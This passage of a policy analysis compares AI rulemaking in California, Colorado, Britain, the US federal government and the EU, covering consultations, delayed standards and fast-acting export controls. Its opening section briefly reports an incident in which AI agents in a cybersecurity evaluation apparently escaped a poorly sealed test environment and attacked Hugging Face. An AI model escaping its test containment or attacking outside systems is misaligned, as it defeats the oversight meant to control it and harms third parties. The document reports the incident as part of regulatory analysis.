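If Newsom had signed SB 1047, most of its duties would have applied from January 2025 and its audit requirement from January 2026. The requirement that developers be able to shut down their largest models would have been in force for about 18 months before the Hugging Face attack. Under the new recommendations, a similar requirement can't begin before 2027.

SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack. Its ban on using dangerous models exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. The damage was also far below the bill's threshold for critical harm. An outside auditor might have noticed that the test environment was poorly sealed, or might have checked the paperwork and missed the problem. The strongest objection to the veto is that by 2026 the state could have had a year and a half of experience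 enforcing such duties, and would have known which of them worked.

Newsom could reply that the recommendations are better than the bill, since they include emergency orders, licensed auditors and a response to AI that designs AI. But much of that improvement came from incidents that happened while the consultation delayed legislation. Evidence of models escaping from tests was not available to him in 2024, and the first expert group did not produce it.

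There is also a less generous view, that the second consultation let Newsom, who is widely expected to run for president, take credit for strong proposals without having to sign or veto them. He asked for the recommendations after the legislature had finished its work for the year, and set a deadline after the election of his successor. In his favour, the deadline was short, the four proposals in the order were specific, and the report was ready almost at once for legislators to use.

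Newsom said that by 1 December four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). He did not name them, but Senator Jerry McNerney had proposed safety standards and compulsory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker had proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development. Newsom planned another executive order for the following week so that agencies could start preparing for laws the legislature had not yet passed. He also wanted a special session to bring the laws into force sooner, but new legislators were due to take their seats on 7 December, so his successor was more likely to decide whether to call one.

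That successor is Xavier Becerra, a Democrat who takes office in January 2027. LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported in September that neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent would commit to Newsom's plans. After winning, Becerra said that the companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and promised to work with the legislature on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting, and real shutdown authority". He called Newsom's report a starting point.

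The promise covers most of the report's main recommendations but leaves out the cap on recursive self-improvement. Becerra said only that he would "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to". He may just be cautious about the most novel proposal, but the cap would also change what the leading companies do more directly than the other measures, which mainly affect how they test and contain their models. A good test of how much of the advice survives will be whether Becerra supports a bill that includes the cap.

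### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado, by contrast, legislated first. On 17 May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205, the first broad state law on AI in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a flat. Companies that developed or used AI for such decisions would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Those using it would also have had to assess its effects and tell people when it contributed to a decision against them. The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

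Polis had doubts about the law when he signed it, and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. A separate bill created a task force of legislators, officials, companies and consumer advocates, which reported in February 2025. It mostly sorted the disputes by how close the two sides were to agreement. The sides could probably agree on some definitions, but they were far from agreement on the duty of care, exemptions for small businesses and how much companies had to disclose.

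In May 2025 the act's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, introduced a bill to amend it but withdrew the bill for lack of agreement. Polis called a special session that August, mainly about the state budget, and legislators tried again to negotiate a compromise. When the talks failed, they moved the start date to 30 June 2026 and left the rest of the text unchanged.

Polis then convened another working group, which agreed on a replacement in March 2026. In April xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued to block the original act, and the federal Justice Department took its side. In May, weeks before the original act was due to take effect, the legislature passed SB 26-189, which repealed it and substituted a narrower law from January 2027. Companies must still notify people, explain decisions that go against them, and offer ways to correct mistakes and ask for human review. They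 no longer have a general duty of care against discrimination or have to carry out impact assessments.

People who favoured the delay can argue that it worked as intended. The first version was hard to apply, smaller firms did not know what compliance would cost, and the state ended up with a law that both sides could accept. Replacing a rule is also cheaper before anyone has spent money complying with it.

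But those two years seem to have produced little learning. The task force collected the parties' positions, which they mostly knew already, and the act never had any effects to study. In the meantime, people who might have faced discrimination had no protection beyond what older laws gave them. The balance of power did change between 2024 and 2026, as companies threatened to leave the state and the federal government became hostile to state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump singled out Colorado's act for criticism in an executive order.

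Without a compromise, the strict version of the act would take effect, which should have pushed companies to offer concessions. That pressure weakened considerably in August 2025, when legislators postponed the act rather than let it take effect. After that, companies could reasonably expect another postponement and had less reason to accept terms they disliked.

### The bill Britain promised

The British government has consulted on AI repeatedly without producing a frontier AI bill. In March 2023 a Conservative government consulted on a plan under which existing regulators would apply shared principles and Parliament would pass no new AI law. In its February 2024 reply, the government accepted that the most capable models would probably need binding rules eventually, but thought it too early to write them.

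Labour disagreed about the timing. In its 2024 election manifesto, it promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government repeated the idea that July in the King's Speech, which sets out planned laws each year. Companies had voluntarily agreed to let the government test their models, and in November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the bill would make those agreements legally binding. It would also make the AI Safety Institute, the government body that does the testing, more independent.

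The government intended to consult on the bill first, but it kept postponing the bill. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers were delaying it to stay aligned with the new Trump administration. By June the explanation was that Kyle wanted a wider bill that also covered copyright, which would take at least another year. The King's Speech of May 2026 still contained no frontier AI bill.

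The government consulted on whether AI companies could train models on copyrighted work, and received more than 11,500 responses. It had preferred to allow such training unless the owner opted out. Fierce objections from musicians, authors and publishers changed ministers' minds, and in March 2026 they announced that they no longer had a preferred option. The announcement came in a report that Parliament had required them to publish within nine months of a 2025 data law. They met the deadline, but the law on AI training did not change.

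Stalling is at most part of the reason for the wait for a frontier bill. The institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, tests leading models and has published a good deal about them, so the government knows more than it did in 2024. Britain is also a smaller market than the United States or the EU, and a developer that disliked its rules could launch elsewhere first. A minister might reasonably prefer voluntary access to models over a legal duty that companies resist.

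The law that British ministers had promised was modest and would mostly have turned companies' existing commitments into legal duties. Britain needed it more if companies were breaking those commitments, but even if they were keeping them, the law would have added little burden. Ministers never said what evidence would settle the question, and the reason for waiting changed from diplomacy to copyright. They also postponed the consultation on the bill, which might have given them useful information.

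### Promises to the White House

The US Congress has also consulted widely on AI. In late 2023 Senate leaders held nine private forums with technology executives, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. The four senators in charge published a "roadmap" in May 2024 that left the drafting of laws to committees. A House task force published a report of more than 250 pages that December. Congress passed some narrow measures, including a 2025 law against non-consensual intimate images, but no general rules for developers of the most capable models.

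Presidents have instead made agreements with companies. In July 2023 seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised President Biden that they would test their models before release and share information about risks. The companies intended these promises to last until regulations covered the same issues. An executive order partly did so in October 2023 by requiring companies to report safety test results for the largest models. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

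The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 resembles the 2023 commitments in some ways. It describes four layers of controls and audits. The signatories promise to meet regularly, and the Accord raises the possibility of later writing its terms into law.

Starting with an agreement lets the signatories begin without waiting for Congress and adjust the controls after each meeting. If the audits work, legislators will have a tested model to copy, which Colorado's legislators lacked in 2024. The timing also suggests that the summer's incidents had some effect in Washington. Less than two weeks earlier, as Kuang reported, Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown in AI development as a "conspiracy".

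But suggesting that the terms could be codified later doesn't oblige anyone to draft a law, and a company that likes the voluntary terms has little reason to press for one. It may also argue, including to states such as California, that the Accord proves a law is unnecessary. Regular meetings don't help unless the participants have to make decisions at them. Until the terms become law, they depend on the signatories' willingness to keep them and on the president's interest in checking that they do.

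Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether consultation is leading to law or postponing it. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but did not publish it, according to Hiscott and colleagues. There may be security reasons for keeping some tests confidential, but legislators can't turn a framework into law if they haven't seen it, and outsiders can't tell whether a company has met it.

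### What set California apart

| Case | Who asked for advice | Date set | What the advice was | Legal result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2024–25 | Governor, after a veto | None in law | Disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection, incident reports | SB 53 | 12 months from veto to signature |
| California, 2026 | Governor | 16 November 2026 | State standards, audits, shutdown orders, a cap on self-improving AI | Bills in draft by December 2026 | 2 months from order to report |
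| Colorado | Legislature, then governor | February 2025 for the task force; the law's start date moved | A list of disputes, then a replacement text | Narrower law from January 2027 | 24 months from first law to replacement |
| United Kingdom | Government | Only for the report on copyright | Strong objections to the copyright plan | No frontier AI bill by May 2026 | 22 months after the promise |
| US federal government | Senate leaders, House leaders and presidents | None for a law | A roadmap and a long task force report | Narrow laws, a revoked order and voluntary terms | 38 months from the 2023 commitments to the Accord |

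A deadline for a report is a weak guide to whether a law will follow. California's 2025 report had no statutory deadline and led to an act within months. Colorado's task force, Britain's copyright officials and California's 2026 advisers all had deadlines and more or less met them, but none of their reports had by itself produced the intended law. Getting a legislature to vote is much harder than getting experts to finish a report on time, and Colorado's experience suggests that even a date set in an act doesn't guarantee a vote.

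Public incidents can't explain SB 53 either, because Newsom signed it ten months before the Hugging Face attack. They probably do explain why, in 2026, he asked for powers he had rejected two years earlier. But Washington responded to the same news with a voluntary accord. Incidents create demand for action, but what politicians do depends on what they have ready.

When California's experts reported, Senator Scott Wiener already had a bill, SB 53, moving through the legislature. Both houses had passed his earlier bill, SB 1047, so legislators had worked through the definitions and knew which companies would object to what. The British government never published a draft bill, and the US Senate's roadmap went to committees that had no agreed text. Colorado had a complete act, but its first task force returned a list of disagreements, and legislators didn't get wording they could pass until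 a second group provided it.

Political will also mattered, but it is a weak explanation because people tend to infer it from the result. A more useful test is whether the person who could block a law had made a commitment before the advice arrived. Newsom had publicly vetoed a popular bill and said he would work with the legislature on another. A second veto would have been embarrassing, particularly of a bill based on his own experts' report. The British government had also made a public promise, but it could break that promise without any one official having to reject a finished bill.

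There are too few cases to separate these causes, and other differences may matter as much. For example, Newsom's party controlled both houses of California's legislature, and most of the leading AI companies are based in the state and can't easily ignore it. The prior bill is still the best-supported explanation, because it helps account for both the speed of SB 53 and the return of the vetoed ideas in 2026.

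Both states that passed a law after consulting did so quickly, but the laws were weaker than the text legislators had started with. Opponents could use the consultation to bargain over each duty, while supporters mostly wanted to save the bill. California's 2026 recommendations are the first to be stronger than the starting text, but companies have not yet had a legislative session in which to negotiate them down.

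## Why did unfinished technical standards postpone the EU's high-risk rules?

Colorado postponed its AI law because legislators and companies could not agree on what it should require. The EU had agreed on its requirements in 2024, but in July 2026 it postponed an important part of its AI Act, the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready.

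The postponed rules cover *high-risk* AI systems. Some are standalone, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Others are built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Their developers will have to manage risks, check training data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, stayed on schedule, so the delay changes little for companies that train the most capable models and matters more to people applying for jobs and loans.

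### How a technical standard gets legal force

Since 1985 the EU has left the details of many product laws to private standards bodies, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The law itself contains only "essential requirements". Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". A company that sells recruitment software can't tell from those words how many errors are too many, or which tests to run. A standard is supposed to answer such questions, and it gets its legal force in five steps:

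1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. They can decline it.
2. Their joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, drafts the text by consensus, which means that experts try to resolve objections before moving on.
3. The national bodies collect public comments on the draft and vote on it, a stage called the enquiry. A second, formal vote normally follows.
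4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its own request.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

Citation creates a *presumption of conformity*. Authorities must assume that a company following the *harmonised standard* meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

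Companies can demonstrate compliance without using a standard, but a regulator may disagree with their approach after they have spent money on it. For some biometric systems, a missing standard also means the developer has to bring in an outside assessor when it could otherwise have assessed the system itself.

### The substitute the Commission did not write

As a fallback for late standards, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write its own *common specifications*, which give companies the same presumption of conformity. The Commission may do so if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards, and if it doesn't expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time.

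CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline in April 2025, so the European Commission could have started drafting common specifications then, but it gave the two organisations more time. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission wrote that it was concerned about the delay but was not planning common specifications "at this stage". It preferred texts that reflected a consensus of industry and society, and thought it could fill gaps with guidance. It would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

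Writing the specifications would also have taken many of the AI Office's few experts, and the Commission has to consult the Act's advisory forum while drafting them. It did not appoint that forum until June 2026, two months before the rules were due to apply. The Commission was responsible for that delay, however, and because it waited for the committee's standards, it ended up without either the standards or specifications to use in their place.

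### Three years of missed deadlines

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, about a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, so the committee began writing standards for a law that could still change. The request covered ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays". In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of individual standards and how they fitted together.

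The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) issued a new request with a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. The committee's secretariat gave the new deadline as August 2026 in a presentation to national governments, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), but the work was late under either date.

The secretariat blamed the delay on the novelty of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. These reasons are plausible, and the last two are partly a result of efforts to make the committee more inclusive.

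In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would complete the six most delayed drafts. Any draft that national bodies approved at the enquiry stage would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

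The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, still went through a formal vote. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The citation came 41 months after the first request and ten weeks after the original start date for the high-risk rules.

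The others were well behind it in July 2026, when the Danish standards body, which runs the committee's secretariat, published a summary (Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026)):

| Standard | Stage |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Approved in July 2026, cited in October |
| Risk management | Public comments until 30 July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Public comments until 30 July 2026 |
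| Logging (part 1 of a wider "trust framework") | Public comments until 20 August 2026 |
| Taxonomy | Public comments until 16 July 2026 |
| Computer vision | Comments received, new vote to follow |
| Data quality | With the Commission, public comments expected from September 2026 |
| Bias | With the Commission, public comments expected from September 2026 |

The summary had no separate entry for conformity assessment, which the Commission had also requested.

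### Who sits on the committee?

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. It later complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The European Commission replied by citing a survey that a task group on the committee had launched in March 2025. Civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts in that survey.

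The two figures don't necessarily conflict. The survey covered the committee's working groups, its results depend on who answered, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. Outsiders can't check whom the experts work for, because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert and a code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. The Commission has no official statistics.

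Some non-corporate groups hold influential positions. An association of small businesses leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. But in a body that works by consensus, the ability to keep attending meetings probably matters more than headcount. The EU gives the trade union confederation an average of €366,000 a year for standards work on all subjects, including AI, and a large technology company can easily spend more than that on a few full-time experts.

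The secrecy is hard to defend because these standards acquire legal force. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public interest in reading them outweighs the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Commission argues that the 2024 ruling doesn't extend to drafts and minutes, since a standard has no legal effect until it is cited. That may be legally correct, but the important choices have been made by then. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), but her office cannot force it to do so.

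### The campaign to stop the clock

While the committee worked, companies lobbied for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on both the high-risk rules and those for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness was influential in Brussels, called for pausing the high-risk rules until the EU better understood their drawbacks.

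The companies' best argument was that a firm needs months to redesign its testing and documentation, and may have to do the work twice if it starts before the standard is final. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing, describes harmonised standards as the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance. It gives particular attention to start-ups and other small firms, which have fewer lawyers to work out what a vague requirement means. Banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, also welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

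Civil society groups answered that the requirements had been public since 2024 and that standards were only one way to meet them. In their view, a delay would favour companies that had waited over those that had prepared, and leave people unprotected from systems the EU already considered dangerous. In November 2025, 127 organisations and trade unions warned that the Commission's wider plans to loosen its digital laws would be the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history.

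Both sides had a point, though they were worried about different things. The companies could estimate what they would spend on staff and consultants, but nobody had a good estimate of how many people would lose a job or loan in the meantime because of a badly tested system.

### How a condition became a date

On 19 November 2025, four months after ruling out a pause, the Commission proposed one in its *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a bill amending several parts of the AI Act. The high-risk rules would have applied to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission decided that companies had adequate support, and to systems inside products twelve months after. Even without that decision, the rules would have applied by fixed deadlines.

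The law firm Kennedys pointed out in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the trigger was the Commission's decision, not the mere availability of standards, though people often describe the arrangement as waiting for standards. The Commission could also have relied on common specifications or its own guidelines, so JTC 21 would not have had a veto.

National governments mostly disliked the idea. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains comments from 21 of them on a later draft that had already switched to fixed dates. Germany thought the Commission's version would prolong uncertainty and preferred a fixed 12-month delay for both groups of systems. If the Commission's version survived, Germany wanted criteria for what counted as "adequate". Denmark, Estonia, Ireland and Sweden also supported fixed dates.

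Austria suggested keeping the original date for the high-risk rules and postponing only the penalties. Regulators could then have advised companies and asked for corrections while the standards were unfinished. Companies would still have had to comply with vague requirements, but they wouldn't have risked a fine for misinterpreting them. The other governments didn't take up the suggestion.

Negotiators for the governments and the European Parliament reached a deal in May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the governments on 29 June. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the high-risk rules would have started.

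| Rule | Original start | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after a decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
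| Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | None | None | 2 December 2026 |

Legislators therefore adopted the longest delay the Commission had proposed for high-risk systems and made it fixed. They were stricter on other rules. Poland called a quick start for the marking rule its first priority, and several other governments also opposed the Commission's six-month grace period, which the final law cut to four months. The law firm Lewis Silkin noted that legislators also kept the duty to register systems that developers judge not to be high-risk, which the Commission had wanted to drop.

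The new prohibitions came from the legislators too. Since 2 December 2026, companies have been banned from selling AI systems designed to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general systems that foreseeably produce such material if their developers have not taken reasonable precautions. Spain had proposed a ban on intimate images early in 2026, and it became enforceable in less than a year without a harmonised standard. Forbidding one kind of output is much easier than specifying good risk management for every kind of recruitment or credit software. But developers still have to judge which precautions are "reasonable", which leaves them with some of the uncertainty that supposedly made the high-risk rules unworkable.

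### What each kind of deadline encourages

Under the Commission's proposal, a company that sold recruitment software and had an expert on JTC 21 might have gained from slow drafting. If the standards had been ready in January 2027 and the Commission had approved them at once, the company's duties would have started in July. A three-month delay in drafting would have postponed those duties until October. Further delay after June 2027 would have gained the company nothing, because the proposal's latest start date would have applied anyway.

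With a fixed date, slow drafting leaves the company less time to prepare without postponing its duties, so the company should want the committee to finish. But the rules can't start early even if the standards are ready, and they may start before the standards exist. A readiness condition would have better protected small firms from having to comply without standards, at least until the latest date the rules could start.

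The fixed date is probably the better design, but only if companies believe it will hold. The earlier date, 2 August 2026, was also fixed, so companies may now expect another postponement, as in Colorado. To prevent this, the adopted law states that the Commission "should ensure" that support is ready in time. That sentence is in the law's explanatory introduction, so the Commission faces no penalty if the support is late.

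The new law also makes the EU more dependent on standards. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it requires the Commission to request joint standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws. A company would then have one set of instructions instead of two, but CEN and CENELEC will have more to write.

### Was the delay necessary?

According to the final text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the rules were postponed because standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, which would have raised costs too much to justify the original date. The state of the drafts supports this. Only one of the planned standards was finished, so most companies would have had to guess what regulators wanted, and some countries had no regulator to ask.

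The length of the delay also looks reasonable given the committee's pace. The quality management standard took just under a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. If the enquiries for the standards on data quality and bias started in September 2026 and the process took as long, the Commission would cite them around September 2027, less than three months before the rules apply. Skipping the formal vote might save some time, but the new deadline is still tight. The Commission may also have to extend its request to CEN and CENELEC first, because it expires in February 2027.

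The public record contains no evidence that any company deliberately slowed the committee's work to delay the law. Companies did have people on the committee, and they cited its lateness when they lobbied for a pause. But the committee had reported serious delays ten months before the company heads wrote their letter. Because the minutes are confidential, any evidence of deliberate delay would be hard to find. Publishing the minutes and the experts' affiliations would be the simplest way to settle the question.

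The delay gave some companies more than 16 extra months. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company can therefore launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Spain wanted all such systems to comply by August 2030, but the final law sets that deadline only for those intended for public authorities. The exemption gives companies a reason to release products before the rules start and then leave their design alone.

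The Commission's choices matter more than the committee's motives, because JTC 21 could not postpone the law by itself. The Commission could have written common specifications, and it also missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, as Denmark complained. National governments were late in appointing regulators. The delay was necessary by the summer of 2026, but largely because those who could have prevented it had waited for others to act.

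In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) makes the opposite objection, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" without fixing this. The adopted law lightens some duties and moves AI in machinery to that sector's own safety rules. But the main requirements for high-risk systems are unchanged, so anyone who thought them excessive in 2024 still has the same reason to object.

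### Standards that came before the law

Organisations can choose whether to follow two older documents. The US standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and the international bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, that December. NIST's framework is free guidance, while a company can pay an auditor to certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001.

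They gain force when contracts or laws refer to them. A customer can make certification a condition of a contract, as Microsoft does for some suppliers of sensitive AI systems. A supplier that lets its certificate lapse may then lose the business, even though no regulator is involved. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies a defence if they discover their own violation through an internal review and substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. Colorado's original act also referred to both documents, but it never took effect.

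Legislators who refer to a finished standard don't have to wait for one to be written, but they have to accept what it contains. The European Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's quality management requirement and rejected it because the standard and the Act had fundamentally different ideas of "risk" and different overall aims. ISO/IEC 42001 mainly helps an organisation pursue its own objectives responsibly, whereas the Act is meant to protect the people the organisation's AI affects. A recruitment company could have a well-run management system and still sell software that treats some applicants unfairly. The EU had good reason to want its own standard, but it set a start date for the rules before it knew how long that standard would take to write.

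## Can binding AI rules be updated as fast as AI changes?

The EU's trouble with standards seems to support the common complaint that law is too slow for AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a June 2026 essay that "policy—and especially legislation—moves very slowly" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Amodei wanted stronger rules, including compulsory testing, but opponents of regulation use the same premise to argue for voluntary ones. Two days after the Axios article appeared, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

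Legislatures are usually slow, but they can let others change the details of a law, so a binding rule can change within months or even days. The quickest methods tend to give companies and the public the least chance to object.

### Reviews scheduled in the AI Act

In the part of the AI Act's introduction that the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 174* reproduces, legislators gave "rapid technological developments" as a reason for regular reviews. The European Commission's *Article 112*, as it stood in April 2026, sets these dates:

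| Subject of the review | First due | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices and the list of high-risk uses | Within a year of August 2024 | Every year |
| New high-risk areas, transparency duties and supervision | August 2028 | Every four years |
| Powers and resources of the AI Office | August 2028 | No |
| Voluntary codes of conduct | August 2028 | Every three years |
| The whole Act | August 2029 | Every four years |
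| Enforcement | August 2031 | No |

The Commission must assess the rules, report on them, and propose amendments where it thinks they are necessary. If it finds nothing to change or finishes late, the rules stay as they are. The yearly assessment comes closest to keeping up with AI, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to follow, because the Commission only has to send its findings to the European Parliament and national governments. It must publish its reports on the whole Act.

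In June 2025 the Commission asked about both lists in a public consultation on high-risk systems. But the first addition to the banned practices, a ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, came from Parliament and national governments. They acted after users of xAI's chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexualised images of real people around New Year. The Commission's bill to postpone the high-risk rules was already under negotiation, so legislators could add the ban to it. That bill took eight months from proposal to publication, which is quick for an EU law. The scandal and the available bill seem to have mattered more than the yearly schedule.

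### What the Commission can change by itself

A *delegated act* lets the Commission change specified parts of an EU law without a new law. Under Article 7 of the AI Act, the Commission can add a use of AI to the high-risk list this way if it falls within one of eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission could probably add software that sets car insurance prices, because the Act already covers access to essential services. It could not add AI companions as a new area. It also cannot change the list of banned practices this way, so if a yearly assessment found a gap there, the Commission could only propose a new law.

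Parliament or the governments can block a delegated act within three months, or six if they ask for more time. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. That power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects. If it ends, the Commission's duty to assess the two lists every year ends too. A company can challenge a delegated act in the EU courts but normally has to show that the act affects it directly.

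If the Commission took six months to gather evidence and draft a change, and nobody extended the three-month objection period, a yearly review would leave the evidence 15 months old on average, compared with 42 months in the earlier example of a four-year cycle. So the AI Act already has a fairly fast procedure for updating the high-risk list, but only for uses similar to those legislators thought of in 2024.

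The Commission can also change the threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that threshold. If it stays fixed, it will cover more and more models that are no longer exceptional as computing gets cheaper, while better training methods may produce dangerous models below it. The Act partly addresses both problems by letting a company argue that its model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and letting the Commission designate a model below it that does. Both remedies work case by case, so they require staff but no amendment to the Act.

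The code of practice for general-purpose models is easier to revise because it is not part of the law. The AI Office organised the drafting, which independent experts led, and published the code in July 2025. Drafting took just over nine months, compared with 41 months for the first harmonised standard, though it missed the legal deadline by ten weeks. The Commission planned to review the code at least every two years. A company that dislikes a new version can refuse to sign it, as Meta refused the first, but must then show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

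Legislators can also reduce how often rules need updating by tying a duty to changes in the product. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes how the AI Act does this for high-risk systems. A developer must have a system assessed again if it makes a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. This duty applies however often developers release new versions. But the paper notes that many smaller updates don't trigger it, even though they can change how far a doctor, for example, should rely on the system's output. Reassessment also leaves the requirements themselves unchanged, and they may become too weak.

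### Yearly advice in California, "interim" rules in China

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change the definitions that contain these thresholds, but the legislature doesn't have to follow its recommendations.

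If the department warned in January 2027 that a small company could train a dangerous model below the threshold, the legislature would probably vote on a bill by September. A bill passed by an ordinary majority would normally take effect in January 2028. By then the evidence would be more than a year old, even if the legislature acted on the first warning. Legislators can make an urgent bill effective immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote. The yearly recommendation is still useful because it gives a legislator who wants to amend the law an official reason to do so.

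China's Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, moved much faster with its first general rules on chatbots and image generators. It published a draft in April 2023 and, with six other agencies, issued the final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July. The rules took effect on 15 August, four months after the draft. The regulators softened several duties before issuing the final version. For example, they replaced a requirement that companies guarantee their training data was true and accurate with one to take effective steps to improve its quality. The final version also exempts AI that a company doesn't offer to the public in China.

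Despite their name, the interim measures have no expiry or review date. Over the next two years, Chinese authorities mostly added to them instead of rewriting them. In 2024 a standards committee published detailed tests, including a bank of at least 2,000 questions for checking a model's answers. Separate rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. Adding to the measures is a practical way to update them because authorities can change the tests without changing the general duty.

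The Chinese agencies could move quickly partly because they didn't need a vote in a legislature and the courts were unlikely to block them. Companies could comment on the draft, and some of their objections evidently led to changes. But many of the tests check for politically forbidden content, and citizens who thought the rules protected the government more than the public had no effective way to contest them.

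### The order that withdrew two models

The US government already had a fast way to change binding rules on AI. Export controls let the Commerce Department restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, and the department usually changes them without public comment. In October 2022 it barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, designed versions just below the limits. A year after the ban, the department changed the way it measured chips, and the ban then covered the new versions.

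Officials can remove such rules just as quickly. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a much wider rule on exports of chips and the most advanced models. Companies were due to start complying with most of it on 15 May, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" for testing and disclaimed any licensing requirement. An October article in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, nonetheless described the result as a licensing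 system in practice.

This order has had one of the clearest effects on a developer of any government measure on AI so far. Anthropic was offering both models and clearly would not have stopped when it did without the order. The case counts against the view that binding rules are necessarily slow.

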